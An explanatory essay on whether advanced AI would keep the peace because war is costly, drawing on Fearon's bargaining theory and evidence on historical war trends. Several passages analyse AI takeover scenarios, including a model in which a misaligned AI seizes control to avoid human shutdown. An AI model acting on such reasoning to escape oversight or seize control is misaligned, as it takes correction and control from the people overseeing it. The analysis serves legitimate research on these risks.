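# Would advanced AI systems keep the peace because war is costly?

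## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

War destroys things that both sides value, including lives, farmland and factories, and uses up labour that could have gone into something else. This makes war a puzzle if governments weigh gains against losses. Whatever terms the fighting ends on, the two sides could have agreed on similar terms at the start and kept what they went on to destroy. The political scientist James Fearon set out an influential version of the puzzle in 1995, and many researchers now study what keeps two sides from reaching such an agreement or sticking to it.

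Writers on artificial intelligence have applied this reasoning to advanced AI. They mostly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human workers across a wide range of the economy, and more capable systems. Such systems might have goals that conflict with human goals or with one another's. But if they are good at predicting consequences, they will foresee that fighting is wasteful, so perhaps they will settle their disputes instead.

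### The argument and its critics

In its strongest form the claim is that capable agents will find a deal whatever their goals. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and war burns resources. An agent that can work this out will prefer a settlement that gives it more than it could expect from fighting, and its opponent will reason the same way. Neither has to like the other, and they need not even want compatible things. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on AI systems that make deals for rival states, illustrates this with a lottery. Two agents whose goals exclude each other entirely would still do better to draw lots, at odds that match each side's chance of winning, than to fight at those odds and pay for the fighting. (The essay makes an exception for agents that value each other's losses, but treats that case as rather contrived.)

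Greater capability may also make deals easier to reach. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) grant that AGIs might be much better than humans at proving facts about themselves and at making promises that others can believe. This is a concession, because they doubt the claim overall and wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict among AI systems.

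Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, defended the claim in an exchange that began in April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post about Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so serves a wide range of goals. Barnett answered that many social scientists, perhaps most, regard war as costlier and riskier than trade between rational parties who have enough information and can negotiate. This argument doesn't require shared values. A simple economic model assumes that a person has no goals in common with a random stranger, and economists have extended it to firms and countries, but it rarely predicts that war will be the norm. Barnett added that most people expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary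 humans, and he saw no good reason to expect otherwise of AI.

A sceptic in the same exchange accepted that the simplest model predicts a settlement, but replied that many departures from it predict war. The sceptic added that economists have not agreed on which richer model explains actual wars. Barnett denied that war between humans and AI was the default, though he did not dispute that it was plausible, with a chance above, say, 10 percent.

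In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AI systems to work within existing institutions by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and acquiring property, partly because he doubts that any single system will be strong enough to overthrow those institutions by surprise. His essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) presents legal autonomy as an alternative to keeping such systems under control. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes giving each superintelligent system legal ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and of the computing power it runs on, so that it has reasons to stay loyal, including protection against other AI systems.

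The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), agrees with Barnett that most conflicts do not end in war, but he thinks war between AI and humans is relatively likely. He argues that humans will find AI capabilities hard to measure, and that those capabilities may grow too fast for a bargain made today to stay credible. The two sides may also lack common features, such as cities, borders and prisoners, that human enemies have used to agree on limits to their wars.

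*AGI and War* raises another reason for doubt, which is that AGI could make conquest more profitable. At present most of the value in production goes to people, who are hard to steal or control, so a conqueror tends to ruin what is worth taking.

These critics disagree with Barnett about whether skill and foresight remove the obstacles to a deal, and about whether the costs of war will fall on the side that decides to fight. They don't dispute that war is costly for at least some, or that AI systems would notice the costs.

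### Who might fight whom

The claim covers several situations, and evidence about one of them may be a poor guide to another.

The conflict might be between two AI systems or two groups of them, which is the case Clifton and colleagues mostly have in mind. Because both parties are software, each could in principle give the other a copy of itself to examine, which no human government can do.

The conflict might instead be between AI systems and humans. Goldstein limits his argument to AI that has goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and has roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones would need no strategy against humans, just as a person needs none to step on an ant-hill. In his account, the AI side need not have a government. It could be one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a company, and the war could be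 a civil war inside an existing state.

Finally, AI systems might negotiate for rival states or firms. The goals would be people's, and people would also bear most of the costs of war. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that peace in this case requires that the systems be able to construct a deal and that the humans trust them. A country that has already made itself unable to make deals would fail the first condition, however skilled its negotiators were.

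An actual war could mix these cases. Barnett said that a war involving AI would probably not have all the humans on one side and all the machines on the other.

### War, conflict and waste

Goldstein defines war as large-scale violence that goes on for some time and that at least one party uses to pursue a goal. This definition would cover a months-long campaign of drone attacks by AI agents but not a single break-in to a computer network.

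Clifton and colleagues define costly conflict more broadly, as an inefficient outcome, meaning there was another available outcome that every party would have preferred. This includes nonviolent outcomes, such as when two firms' AI negotiators let a contract lapse that both firms would have been glad to sign.

Most wars are conflicts in this sense, but some may not be. If one side would rather fight to the end than accept any terms its enemy would accept, there is no alternative that both sides would prefer to war. The war is then "efficient" in the technical sense, however many people it kills, and the argument from cost does not apply to it.

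### Strategy without human motives

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats an AI system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, with no claim about its inner states. For example, a chess program that protects its queen feels no anxiety about losing it, but an opponent who predicts its moves by treating it as though it wanted to win will do better than one who doesn't. Goldstein likewise defines strategic reasoning as an ability to anticipate what other agents will decide and build those predictions into a plan.

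An agent of this kind can come into conflict with others without hatred, pride or ambition, because more power and resources would help it towards whatever its goal is. It may also lack human motives for avoiding war. An AI system that can restore its lost copies from a backup may not dread casualties the way a human government may, and the argument from cost works only with costs that matter to the agent.

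### Some ideas from game theory

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. (All numbers from here on are illustrative, except those from Saklakov's model.) If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost A 0.1 whoever wins, then the expected value of war for A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same as the value of getting half the prize for certain.

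That last step assumes that A values the prize in proportion to the share it gets, which may not be true. Utility is a number that stands for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. If the first half of the prize matters more to A than the second, half the prize might have a utility of 0.7 and the whole a utility of 1. A would then prefer a sure half to a coin toss for everything, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that likes risk would choose the toss. When Clifton and colleagues call an agent rational, they mean that it maximises expected utility, whatever it wants.

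A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, so two sensible drivers from countries with different rules can collide.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, and it is a bad one. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to arm without seeing the other's decision. Each cell gives A's utility, then B's.

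| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by disarming. So A arms in either case, B reasons identically, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The outcome is inefficient. Making the players cleverer would not help, since a cleverer player only sees more quickly that arming pays. A binding contract would help. (The cell in which A arms and B disarms, incidentally, counts as efficient, because nothing else on offer would give A as much as 4. Efficiency is no guarantee of fairness.)

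Alignment is how much weight an AI system's goals give to what humans want. Mohseni represents it by a number α between 0 and 1. The system multiplies its own goal output by 1 − α, multiplies the human payoff by α, and adds the two. Suppose clearing a forest for a data centre would gain the system 10 units of its goal and cost humans 30. With α at 0.1, the system weighs a gain of 9 against a loss of 3 and clears the forest. With α at 0.5, it weighs 5 against 15 and leaves the forest alone. As Mohseni warns, these figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so a particular value of α means little by itself.

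Saklakov (2026) combines several of these ideas in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI system earns a fixed reward in every period it runs, and its human overseers have a 1 percent chance per period of shutting it down for good. The system can instead seize control, which always succeeds but has a one-off cost. If it discounts each period's reward by 1 percent relative to the one before, staying under human control is worth about 50 periods of reward, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. A misaligned system therefore stays under human control only if a takeover would cost it more than about 49 periods of reward. Saklakov models an aligned system as one for which that cost is enormous. When the overseers can also reason about the system's incentives, peace can be an equilibrium only if the system would be worse off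 fighting, because otherwise the overseers would foresee the takeover and shut the system down first.

This looks bad for the claim, but the model leaves out bargaining, which the claim relies on. The chance of shutdown is fixed, so the overseers cannot offer to lower it in return for good behaviour. Saklakov has worked out the incentive to fight only for the case where no bargain is available.

### Peace and a good outcome

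The absence of war would not mean that the parties will cooperate or that humans will be fine. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* predicts that misaligned AGI would cooperate with humans, purposely avoid them or ignore them, and only the first of these is cooperation. A takeover that succeeded within an hour would not be a war in Goldstein's sense, because it would involve no sustained violence, but it could still be a disaster.

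Even real cooperation can go badly for the weaker side. Mohseni's central point is that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. That can be worse than what it had before the parties met. Suppose that what humans had before AI was worth 1, that they would have 0.4 if talks broke down, and that they accept a deal worth 0.5. Both sides prefer the deal to a breakdown, and it need not waste anything, but it leaves humans with half of what they had.

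Some well-known hopes about AI concern the human share. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even when AI is better at every task, and the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks humans could live on income from their property under a law that all parties accept. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient because humans set its goals. Any of these hopes could be wrong without a war. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that growing AI capability will worsen the human disagreement point. He accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without touching anything humans have would leave them no worse off. Barnett goes further, arguing that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them.

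### How bargaining fails

Clifton and colleagues argue that rational agents reach inefficient outcomes only through hidden information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination, apart from a few edge cases that they find implausible. Some preferences make each of these failures more dangerous, and a large gap in strength raises a difficulty of its own. In more detail, the ways in which a deal can fail, or leave one side badly off, are these:

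- One side may have private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to conceal it.
- Both sides may prefer a deal to a war and fight anyway, because at least one of them has no way to make its promise believable.
- A side whose power is declining may start a preventive war, attacking before its rival grows stronger.
- Either side may attack early if striking first improves its chance of winning.
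- Each side may bind itself to a demand before it knows what the other has demanded, and the two demands may add up to more than there is to divide.
- An agent that likes risk, or that welcomes its opponent's losses, will accept fewer deals than the material costs of war would suggest.
- One side may be so strong that war costs it almost nothing, in which case the weaker side has little leverage, meaning little ability to withhold what the other needs or to impose costs on it, and may get peace only on very poor terms.

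## Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

The argument from cost rests on a short piece of algebra in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. A's share is x, so B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A bears a cost c_A and B bears a cost c_B, both greater than zero.

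War is then a lottery with an entry fee. A has a chance p of getting 1 and pays c_A, so war is worth p − c_A to A. By the same reasoning it is worth 1 − p − c_B to B. Suppose for now that each side values territory in proportion to how much it gets. A will prefer any peaceful division in which x is greater than p − c_A. B will prefer any division in which 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, and rearranging this gives x less than p + c_B. So both sides prefer peace whenever

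p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

These values of x make up the bargaining range. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A), which comes to c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war. Since both costs are positive, the range always contains something. (If one end falls below 0 or above 1, the range stops there, because nobody can hold less than none of the territory or more than all of it.)

In the earlier example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to it. If B's cost is also 0.1, war is worth 0.3 to B, and both sides prefer any x between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If A's chance of winning were 80 percent, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, which is better for A but just as wide. In this model, a lopsided balance of power changes the terms of the deal but gives neither side a reason to fight.

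In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how to do it. Either of them can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither will settle for less than $30. Any split that gives each person between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting. This range is $40 wide because the fight would cost them $40 together.

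Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of the formal research, *Causes of War*, gives a quicker proof. If A's share equals its chance of winning (x = p), A gets for certain what it would win on average by fighting, and it avoids c_A. The same is true of B, whose share is 1 − p.

### The puzzle

According to Fearon, most historians and political scientists think that in many or most wars the leaders saw fighting as a costly but worthwhile gamble, and in that sense wanted it. On this view, such wars need little explanation, because there was no settlement that both sides would have preferred.

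A leader may be right to expect a gain from war, but getting the same gain without fighting would be better, and the other side would also rather avoid the fighting. Fearon calls war inefficient ex post, meaning after the fact, but both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what blocked the earlier deal, not just why fighting looked attractive. Clifton and colleagues start their analysis of AGI conflict from the same puzzle.

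Anarchy, the absence of any world government that could punish an aggressor, is a familiar explanation for war, but it explains only why states are able to fight. Fearon quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote in 1959 that war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it. That doesn't explain why states would choose an option that costs them both something when they could negotiate. The two people with $100 have no police to call either, and they would still save $40 between them by settling.

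Fearon makes the same objection to the security dilemma, in which the weapons one state buys for its own safety make its neighbour less safe. The dilemma gives the neighbour cause to worry, but it doesn't explain why the two states can't reach a deal. He does think anarchy contributes to some wars, because without an enforcer one side may have good reason to break a promise. But anyone who explains a war this way has to show which promise fails and why.

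Another common explanation is that war happens when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's influential formal version of this idea, war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from staying at peace. In the $100 example, the expected benefit of fighting is $50 and the cost is $20, so the benefits exceed the costs for both people, yet both would do better with an even split.

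One side can still expect to gain from a costly war if the other already holds most of the prize. Suppose A has $10 of the $100 and B has $90. A would gain $20 on average by fighting. But B's $90 would fall to $30 on average, so B would do much better to give A enough to bring it up to, say, $35 and keep $65. A has a reason to want a different division, but the two sides can agree on one without fighting.

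### What the proof assumes

Fearon lists three assumptions and considers none of them especially strong.

Fearon first assumes that there is a true probability p that A would win, and that both sides know there is one, though they may disagree about its value. If each of the two people with $100 is sure of winning, each values the fight at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. More generally, no deal will look acceptable to both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + c_A + c_B. Fearon replies that rational parties would realise that their estimates can't both be right, and that a deal better than war must therefore exist. That seems correct, but the parties can know that such a deal exists and still be far from knowing what its terms are.

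The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If the sides dislike risk, peace is easier. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share. A war at even odds has an expected utility of 0.5 before costs. A quarter of the territory also has a utility of 0.5, so even if war had no costs, both sides would prefer any division that gave each of them more than a quarter. A taste for risk can leave no division that both sides prefer to war. Fearon compares a leader with such a taste to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets that will eventually wipe out his own state. He doubts that many leaders have been like that, though he allows that Hitler may have been.

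Finally, Fearon assumes that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem indivisible, but the side that gives way can usually accept something else in return. States have often sold what they might have fought over, as France did with Louisiana and Russia did with Alaska.

If payment is impossible, the parties can hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, as in *Freeing Thucydides*. Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such a lottery is better than war even for parties that like risk, because they still get to gamble. It is hard to make the loser accept the result, which Powell treats as a commitment problem.

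Baliga and Sjöström list further simplifications in the standard model. Each side acts as a single decision-maker, nobody misperceives anything, a war settles the dispute for good, and neither side has to choose between spending on weapons and spending on other things. Some of these matter a great deal. If the people who choose war aren't the ones who suffer from it, for instance, c_A and c_B have to stand for what those people themselves lose from the fighting, which may be very little. Fearon thinks this problem is very important in practice, but he leaves it out to find out whether a unified and rational state would ever fight.

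The example leaves out arms spending, which can make peace expensive too. Suppose the two people with $100 can keep the peace only if each spends $25 on weapons to deter the other, and a fight would end the need for weapons. Peace then leaves them $50 to share, while a fight leaves $60. Each expects $30 from fighting, and no split of $50 can give both of them that much. Powell argues that states in this position may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

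The restriction to two parties also matters. Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, considers societies that could split along several lines, such as class, region or religion. He finds that costly conflict over private, divisible resources is hard to prevent in such societies, even if everyone has complete information and can commit to payments among all the groups.

A three-party example (simpler than Ray's setting) shows how this can happen. Suppose three parties share a prize worth 1, and any two of them can join forces against the third, with a 90 percent chance of winning and a joint cost of 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to any pair, so a peaceful division has to give every pair at least 0.8. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each party twice, so the parties would need 3 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 1.2 between them, but the prize is worth only 1. Each possible war is still wasteful,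 and both of its sides would prefer some peaceful division, but that division gives another pair a reason to fight. Ray finds that the same variety of groupings makes a society more stable when the conflict is over public goods, which people enjoy in common. Still, if a conflict over AI involved several groups of humans and several groups of AI systems, the two-party theorem alone would not guarantee a peaceful division that satisfied every possible alliance.

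### When war destroys part of the prize

In Fearon's version, the costs of war are separate from the prize, like the soldiers a state loses while fighting over an undamaged province. In the version Powell uses, war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so the winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing.

War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A wants x to be at least p(1 − d). B wants 1 − x to be at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so x can be no higher than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range runs from

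p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d),

and its width works out at d. As before, what the parties can share is exactly what the war would have destroyed.

Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to A and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to B, so the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44. (A preprint of Goldstein's paper uses this version but gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which here is 0.56. That is what B expects from war, so it is the least that B will keep. A deal that gave A 0.5 would leave B with only 0.5, and B would rather fight.)

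The two versions give different results as the prize grows. Fearon measures costs relative to what the parties could win, so c_A and c_B are large whenever there is little to gain, even if the war would do little damage, and they shrink as the prize grows if the damage stays the same. If the two people in his example were dividing $1,000 and a fight still cost each of them $20, the range would run from $480 to $520, which is still $40 wide but only 4 percent of the prize.

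A narrower range of acceptable deals leaves less room for error. Suppose each side slightly overestimates its chance of winning, putting it at 53 percent, and expects $20 in damage from fighting. With $100 at stake, each values the fight at $33, and they can easily settle. With $1,000 at stake, each values it at $510, and no split will satisfy both. So a small disagreement about strength that would be harmless in a dispute over a border village could prevent a deal over control of the world economy if the expected damage were the same.

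In Powell's version, the damage grows with the prize, so the range stays the same fraction of the prize. Which version fits a conflict involving AI would depend on what the fighting destroyed. If the parties were fighting over data centres and power stations and wrecked many of them, Powell's version would fit better. If the prize were long-term control and the losses could be rebuilt in a few years, Fearon's would fit better, and the costs might be small compared with the stakes.

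### A deal that exists may still fail

The theorem guarantees that acceptable deals exist, but it doesn't describe how the parties would reach one. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a game in which both sides know the odds of winning and the costs of war. Each side simultaneously demands a share, and war follows if the demands add up to more than 1. Suppose each demands everything, and each would rather fight than get nothing. If A alone lowers its demand, the total is still more than 1 and war follows, unless A asks for nothing, which is worse for A than war. Neither side can do better by changing only its own demand, so war is an equilibrium. The game also has peaceful equilibria.

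Baliga and Sjöström show that if the two sides agree on the balance of power, and attacking first brings no advantage, then a deal that divides territory in proportion to strength is self-enforcing. Neither side needs to trust the other, because each prefers its share to war. But this holds only while each side's chance of winning stays the same. If A has half the territory because its chance of winning is one half, and next year that chance rises to 0.8, A may get more by fighting.

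The deal also doesn't have to be fair. A split of $69 and $31 and an even split are both in the range, and the outcome depends largely on who makes the final offer. In Powell's model, B makes one proposal, which A can accept, reject or answer with war. If A expects more from war than it has now, B offers p(1 − d), which is just as good for A as war, and B keeps everything saved by not fighting. In a similar model of Fearon's, A moves first and leaves B with the least it will tolerate. When the odds of winning are very unequal, the weaker side may do badly under any deal in the range.

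Powell thinks another implication of these models is a reason not to rely on them alone. If both sides know everything relevant, B should always concede enough to satisfy A, however much that is, because B can keep what the war would have destroyed. He doesn't think this fits the months before the Second World War. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became less willing to concede as it grew more certain of his aims. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. On Powell's reading, Britain and Germany would have fought even without any uncertainty, so there must be causes of war that better information would not remove.

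## What the history of war says about costs and peace

Wars have always been costly, so cost alone has not kept the peace among humans. It may still have made war rarer, and costlier wars may be rarer than less costly ones.

### Norman Angell and 1914

The English journalist Norman Angell made the best-known argument from cost before the First World War. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he claimed that conquest no longer paid. Wealth in industrial countries rested on credit and commercial contracts, so a conqueror who seized property would wreck the credit behind it, and the collapse would spread to the conqueror's own economy. A conqueror who left property with its owners would gain nothing. Angell noted that when Germany annexed Alsace after its war with France, no individual German acquired Alsatian property as spoils. He also pointed out that Belgium's 3 percent government bonds traded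 at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors apparently thought their money was safer with Belgium, though it was far weaker than Germany.

Angell's claim is stronger than Fearon's, under which the winner of a war may profit from it. If Angell is right, holding the territory is worth nothing to A, so war is worth −c_A to A even when A is certain to win.

Angell wrote that war was futile, and that peace depended on people coming to realise this. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* corrects the common belief that he said war had become impossible. When several Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1912, the *Review of Reviews* ran an article called "The Débâcle of Norman Angell". He replied within months, in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), that the illusion was the belief that war brings benefits, not the belief that war was likely, and that whether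 war came would depend on how wisely the parties behaved.

In his account of the Balkan war, Angell admitted that the Ottoman rulers had lived on taxes taken from the peoples they conquered, in a region that the growth of European trade had largely bypassed. He thought such a system was bound to break down, but by his own reckoning it had lasted 400 years. So conquest could support a ruling class for centuries where wealth took a form that soldiers could collect.

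Angell also argued that wealth belongs to individuals and not to territories, so a country gains nothing by acquiring land. In *Angell, Ralph Norman*, the historian Martin Ceadel (2015) points out that by the same logic a country loses nothing by surrendering land, and so has no reason to pay for an army. Angell sometimes admitted this, but he also said that he would not cut Britain's defence budget until all sides had accepted his thesis. A state that understands that war is futile may still need weapons if its neighbour does not understand this.

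In 1914 the major European powers began a war that lasted four years, even though their banks and merchants depended on one another. The war shows that very high costs are not enough to keep the peace. It doesn't refute Angell, who never said that the powers wouldn't fight. Someone who expects peace among AI systems could reply that the leaders of 1914 misjudged the costs and that a better forecaster would have avoided the mistake. This is probably partly right, but Germany's leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, and better forecasts of the costs would not have removed that fear.

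### Most disputes do not become wars

The First World War is also a poor sample of rivalries, because people study it for the failure of peace. In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Blattman starts with the far more numerous rivals who hate each other but don't fight. He thinks they avoid war because it is too costly, and that any war therefore needs a special explanation.

One of his examples comes from a 1996 comparison of actual and possible ethnic conflicts by Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin. They counted the pairs of ethnic groups in Africa that lived close enough to clash, and then the pairs that did. In a typical year, there was roughly one outbreak of violence for every 2,000 pairs that could have clashed.

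A rate of 1 in 2,000 a year is low, and it gives a particular pair about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one outbreak in 50 years. But on a continent with thousands of such pairs, violence will break out somewhere in most years.

The rate also depends on how many pairs a researcher counts. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset notes in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of countries, so dividing wars by pairs can show a decline even when war has not become rarer. Fifty countries make 1,225 pairs and 200 countries make 19,900. If the world had one new war every two years in both cases, the rate per pair would fall by a factor of 16. Pairs that have nothing to fight over lower the rate in the same way.

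Even if everyone agreed on the rate, it would not show that cost was the reason for it. Fearon and Laitin themselves attributed much of the peace to social arrangements. In one, a group punishes its own members for attacking outsiders, which works because members can identify the culprit more easily than outsiders can. Fear of escalating revenge also restrains people, and this is closer to an argument from cost.

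### Trade and nuclear weapons

A better test is whether war becomes rarer as its cost rises. The simplest bargaining model does not predict this, because in that model any positive cost is enough for peace. Extra cost matters only if something else pushes the two sides towards war, such as overconfidence, which a higher cost can offset. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning. Their estimates add up to 120 percent, so they fight if the total cost of war is 10 percent of the value of what is at stake, but can settle if it is 30 percent.

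Trade should raise the cost of war, because fighting usually interrupts it. In 1997 the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett published a study of pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. For each pair and year, they recorded whether there was a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. They also measured trade between the two states as a share of each one's economy, and used the lower share. Pairs that traded more by this measure had fewer disputes, even after they allowed for democracy, alliances and distance.

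There are several reasons to be cautious about the evidence that trade reduces conflict. Most militarised disputes fall far short of war. Firms also prefer to trade where they expect peace, so peace may be partly a cause of trade. And disputes cluster in time, because two states that fought last year are more likely to clash this year. When Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker reanalysed the data in 1998 to allow for this clustering, they still found an effect of democracy but no longer found one of trade.

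Erik Gartzke proposed a different economic explanation in 2007. He argued that rich countries have less to gain from seizing land, and that open financial markets give governments ways to show resolve without fighting. When he added measures of development, financial openness and shared interests to the statistical model, democracy no longer predicted peace. His point about land is close to Angell's view and is more about what a conqueror can gain than what a war costs.

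A more recent study, Choi's (2024) *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, examined the theory that a state is deterred by its trade with its target's allies rather than with the target itself. The theory's author had tested it on disputes short of war, but Choi tested it on wars and found no effect. This counts against only one theory about trade, but it suggests that evidence about minor disputes may not carry over to the most destructive conflicts.

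Nuclear weapons raise the possible cost of war far more than trade does. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that two states with nuclear weapons were much less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states, though they took more risks in smaller disputes. War was more likely if only one of the two had them.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller replied in 2015 that the evidence did not support the main result. The earlier estimate implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Such a large number suggests a problem with the estimate, because when a data set contains no wars between nuclear states, a standard statistical model's estimate of the effect can grow without limit. Using methods suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war. They did find more low-level conflict when only one side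 had nuclear weapons, but not more war.

This doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Very few pairs of states have both had them, and most of those pairs would probably have stayed at peace anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war against each other, which is important evidence, but it is a single case. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, when both had nuclear weapons, but stopped well short of using them.

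### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that nearly every kind of violence, including war, has declined over the long run. If war has declined, its rising costs could be part of the reason. Pinker conceded that the figures for earlier centuries are poor, and *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* notes that he wrote that nobody will ever really know which century was the worst.

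The data for the last two centuries are better, and much of the debate is about the "long peace", the period since 1945, which has had few very large wars. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked whether chance could explain why there have been so few.

The difficulty is that most wars are fairly small but a few are gigantic, a pattern called a power law. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset writes, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that there were no giants left.

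Clauset used a list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter. Large wars began at the following rates:

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated histories in which the odds of a war being large never change, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. About 62 percent of these histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. That peace would have to continue at the same rate for about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. In the same model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within any given 100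 years is 43 percent.

A test like this can easily miss a real change, because large wars are rare. Clauset accepts that a change may have happened, but thinks it cannot have been dramatic. He also counts deaths in absolute numbers, whereas Pinker puts much weight on deaths relative to population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. His objection is fair if the question is how often humans start large wars, but less relevant if the question is how likely a given person is to die in one.

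The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to his project's website, *Trends in International Warfare*, extremely lethal wars are as likely now as in the 1930s. His results on how often conflicts start are more mixed. He reports that the typical rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding jumps during the World Wars, and then fell by more than half (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019).

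Other statisticians have found a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also studied 95 wars, from 1816 to 2007, but modelled wars of every size, while earlier work had concentrated on the largest. They found that the pattern of deaths most likely shifted in 1950, and that wars were less deadly afterwards. A similar analysis, which the University of York described in *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020), found that the world had become more peaceful over the previous 30 years.

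These findings conflict less than they seem. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* points out that battle deaths can fall after 1945 even if the process that generates wars stays the same, because that process produces long quiet spells. It also notes that Clauset and Braumoeller rely on not having found a difference between the periods before and after the Second World War, which is weaker evidence than showing there is none.

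Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports that 65 armed conflicts in 2025 involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts killed at least 1,000 people each in battle, Uppsala's threshold for a war. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same programme's data, adds that the number of conflicts between states doubled from 2024 to 2025. These figures make it harder to treat the long peace as permanent, though two or three bad years are too few to settle an argument about two centuries.

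The debate gives only modest support to the idea that the cost of war keeps the peace. Weapons became far more destructive after 1945, and researchers still disagree about whether the risk of a large war changed. But most states have never had nuclear weapons or fought a state that had them, so the cost of war may have risen much less for them.

### Wars that continue while both sides pay

The argument from cost applies during a war as well as before it. A and B can't recover the losses they have already suffered, but each further month of fighting will add to them. So on any day of the war there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting on. If avoiding losses were the main influence on whether two sides fight, wars would be short.

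Wars between states are often short. Powell cites figures for 78 such wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen lasted at least three years, and six of those lasted at least five. In Clauset's list, 79 percent of wars ended within two years. These figures are consistent with the idea that both sides learn what they need to know to settle from a few months of fighting.

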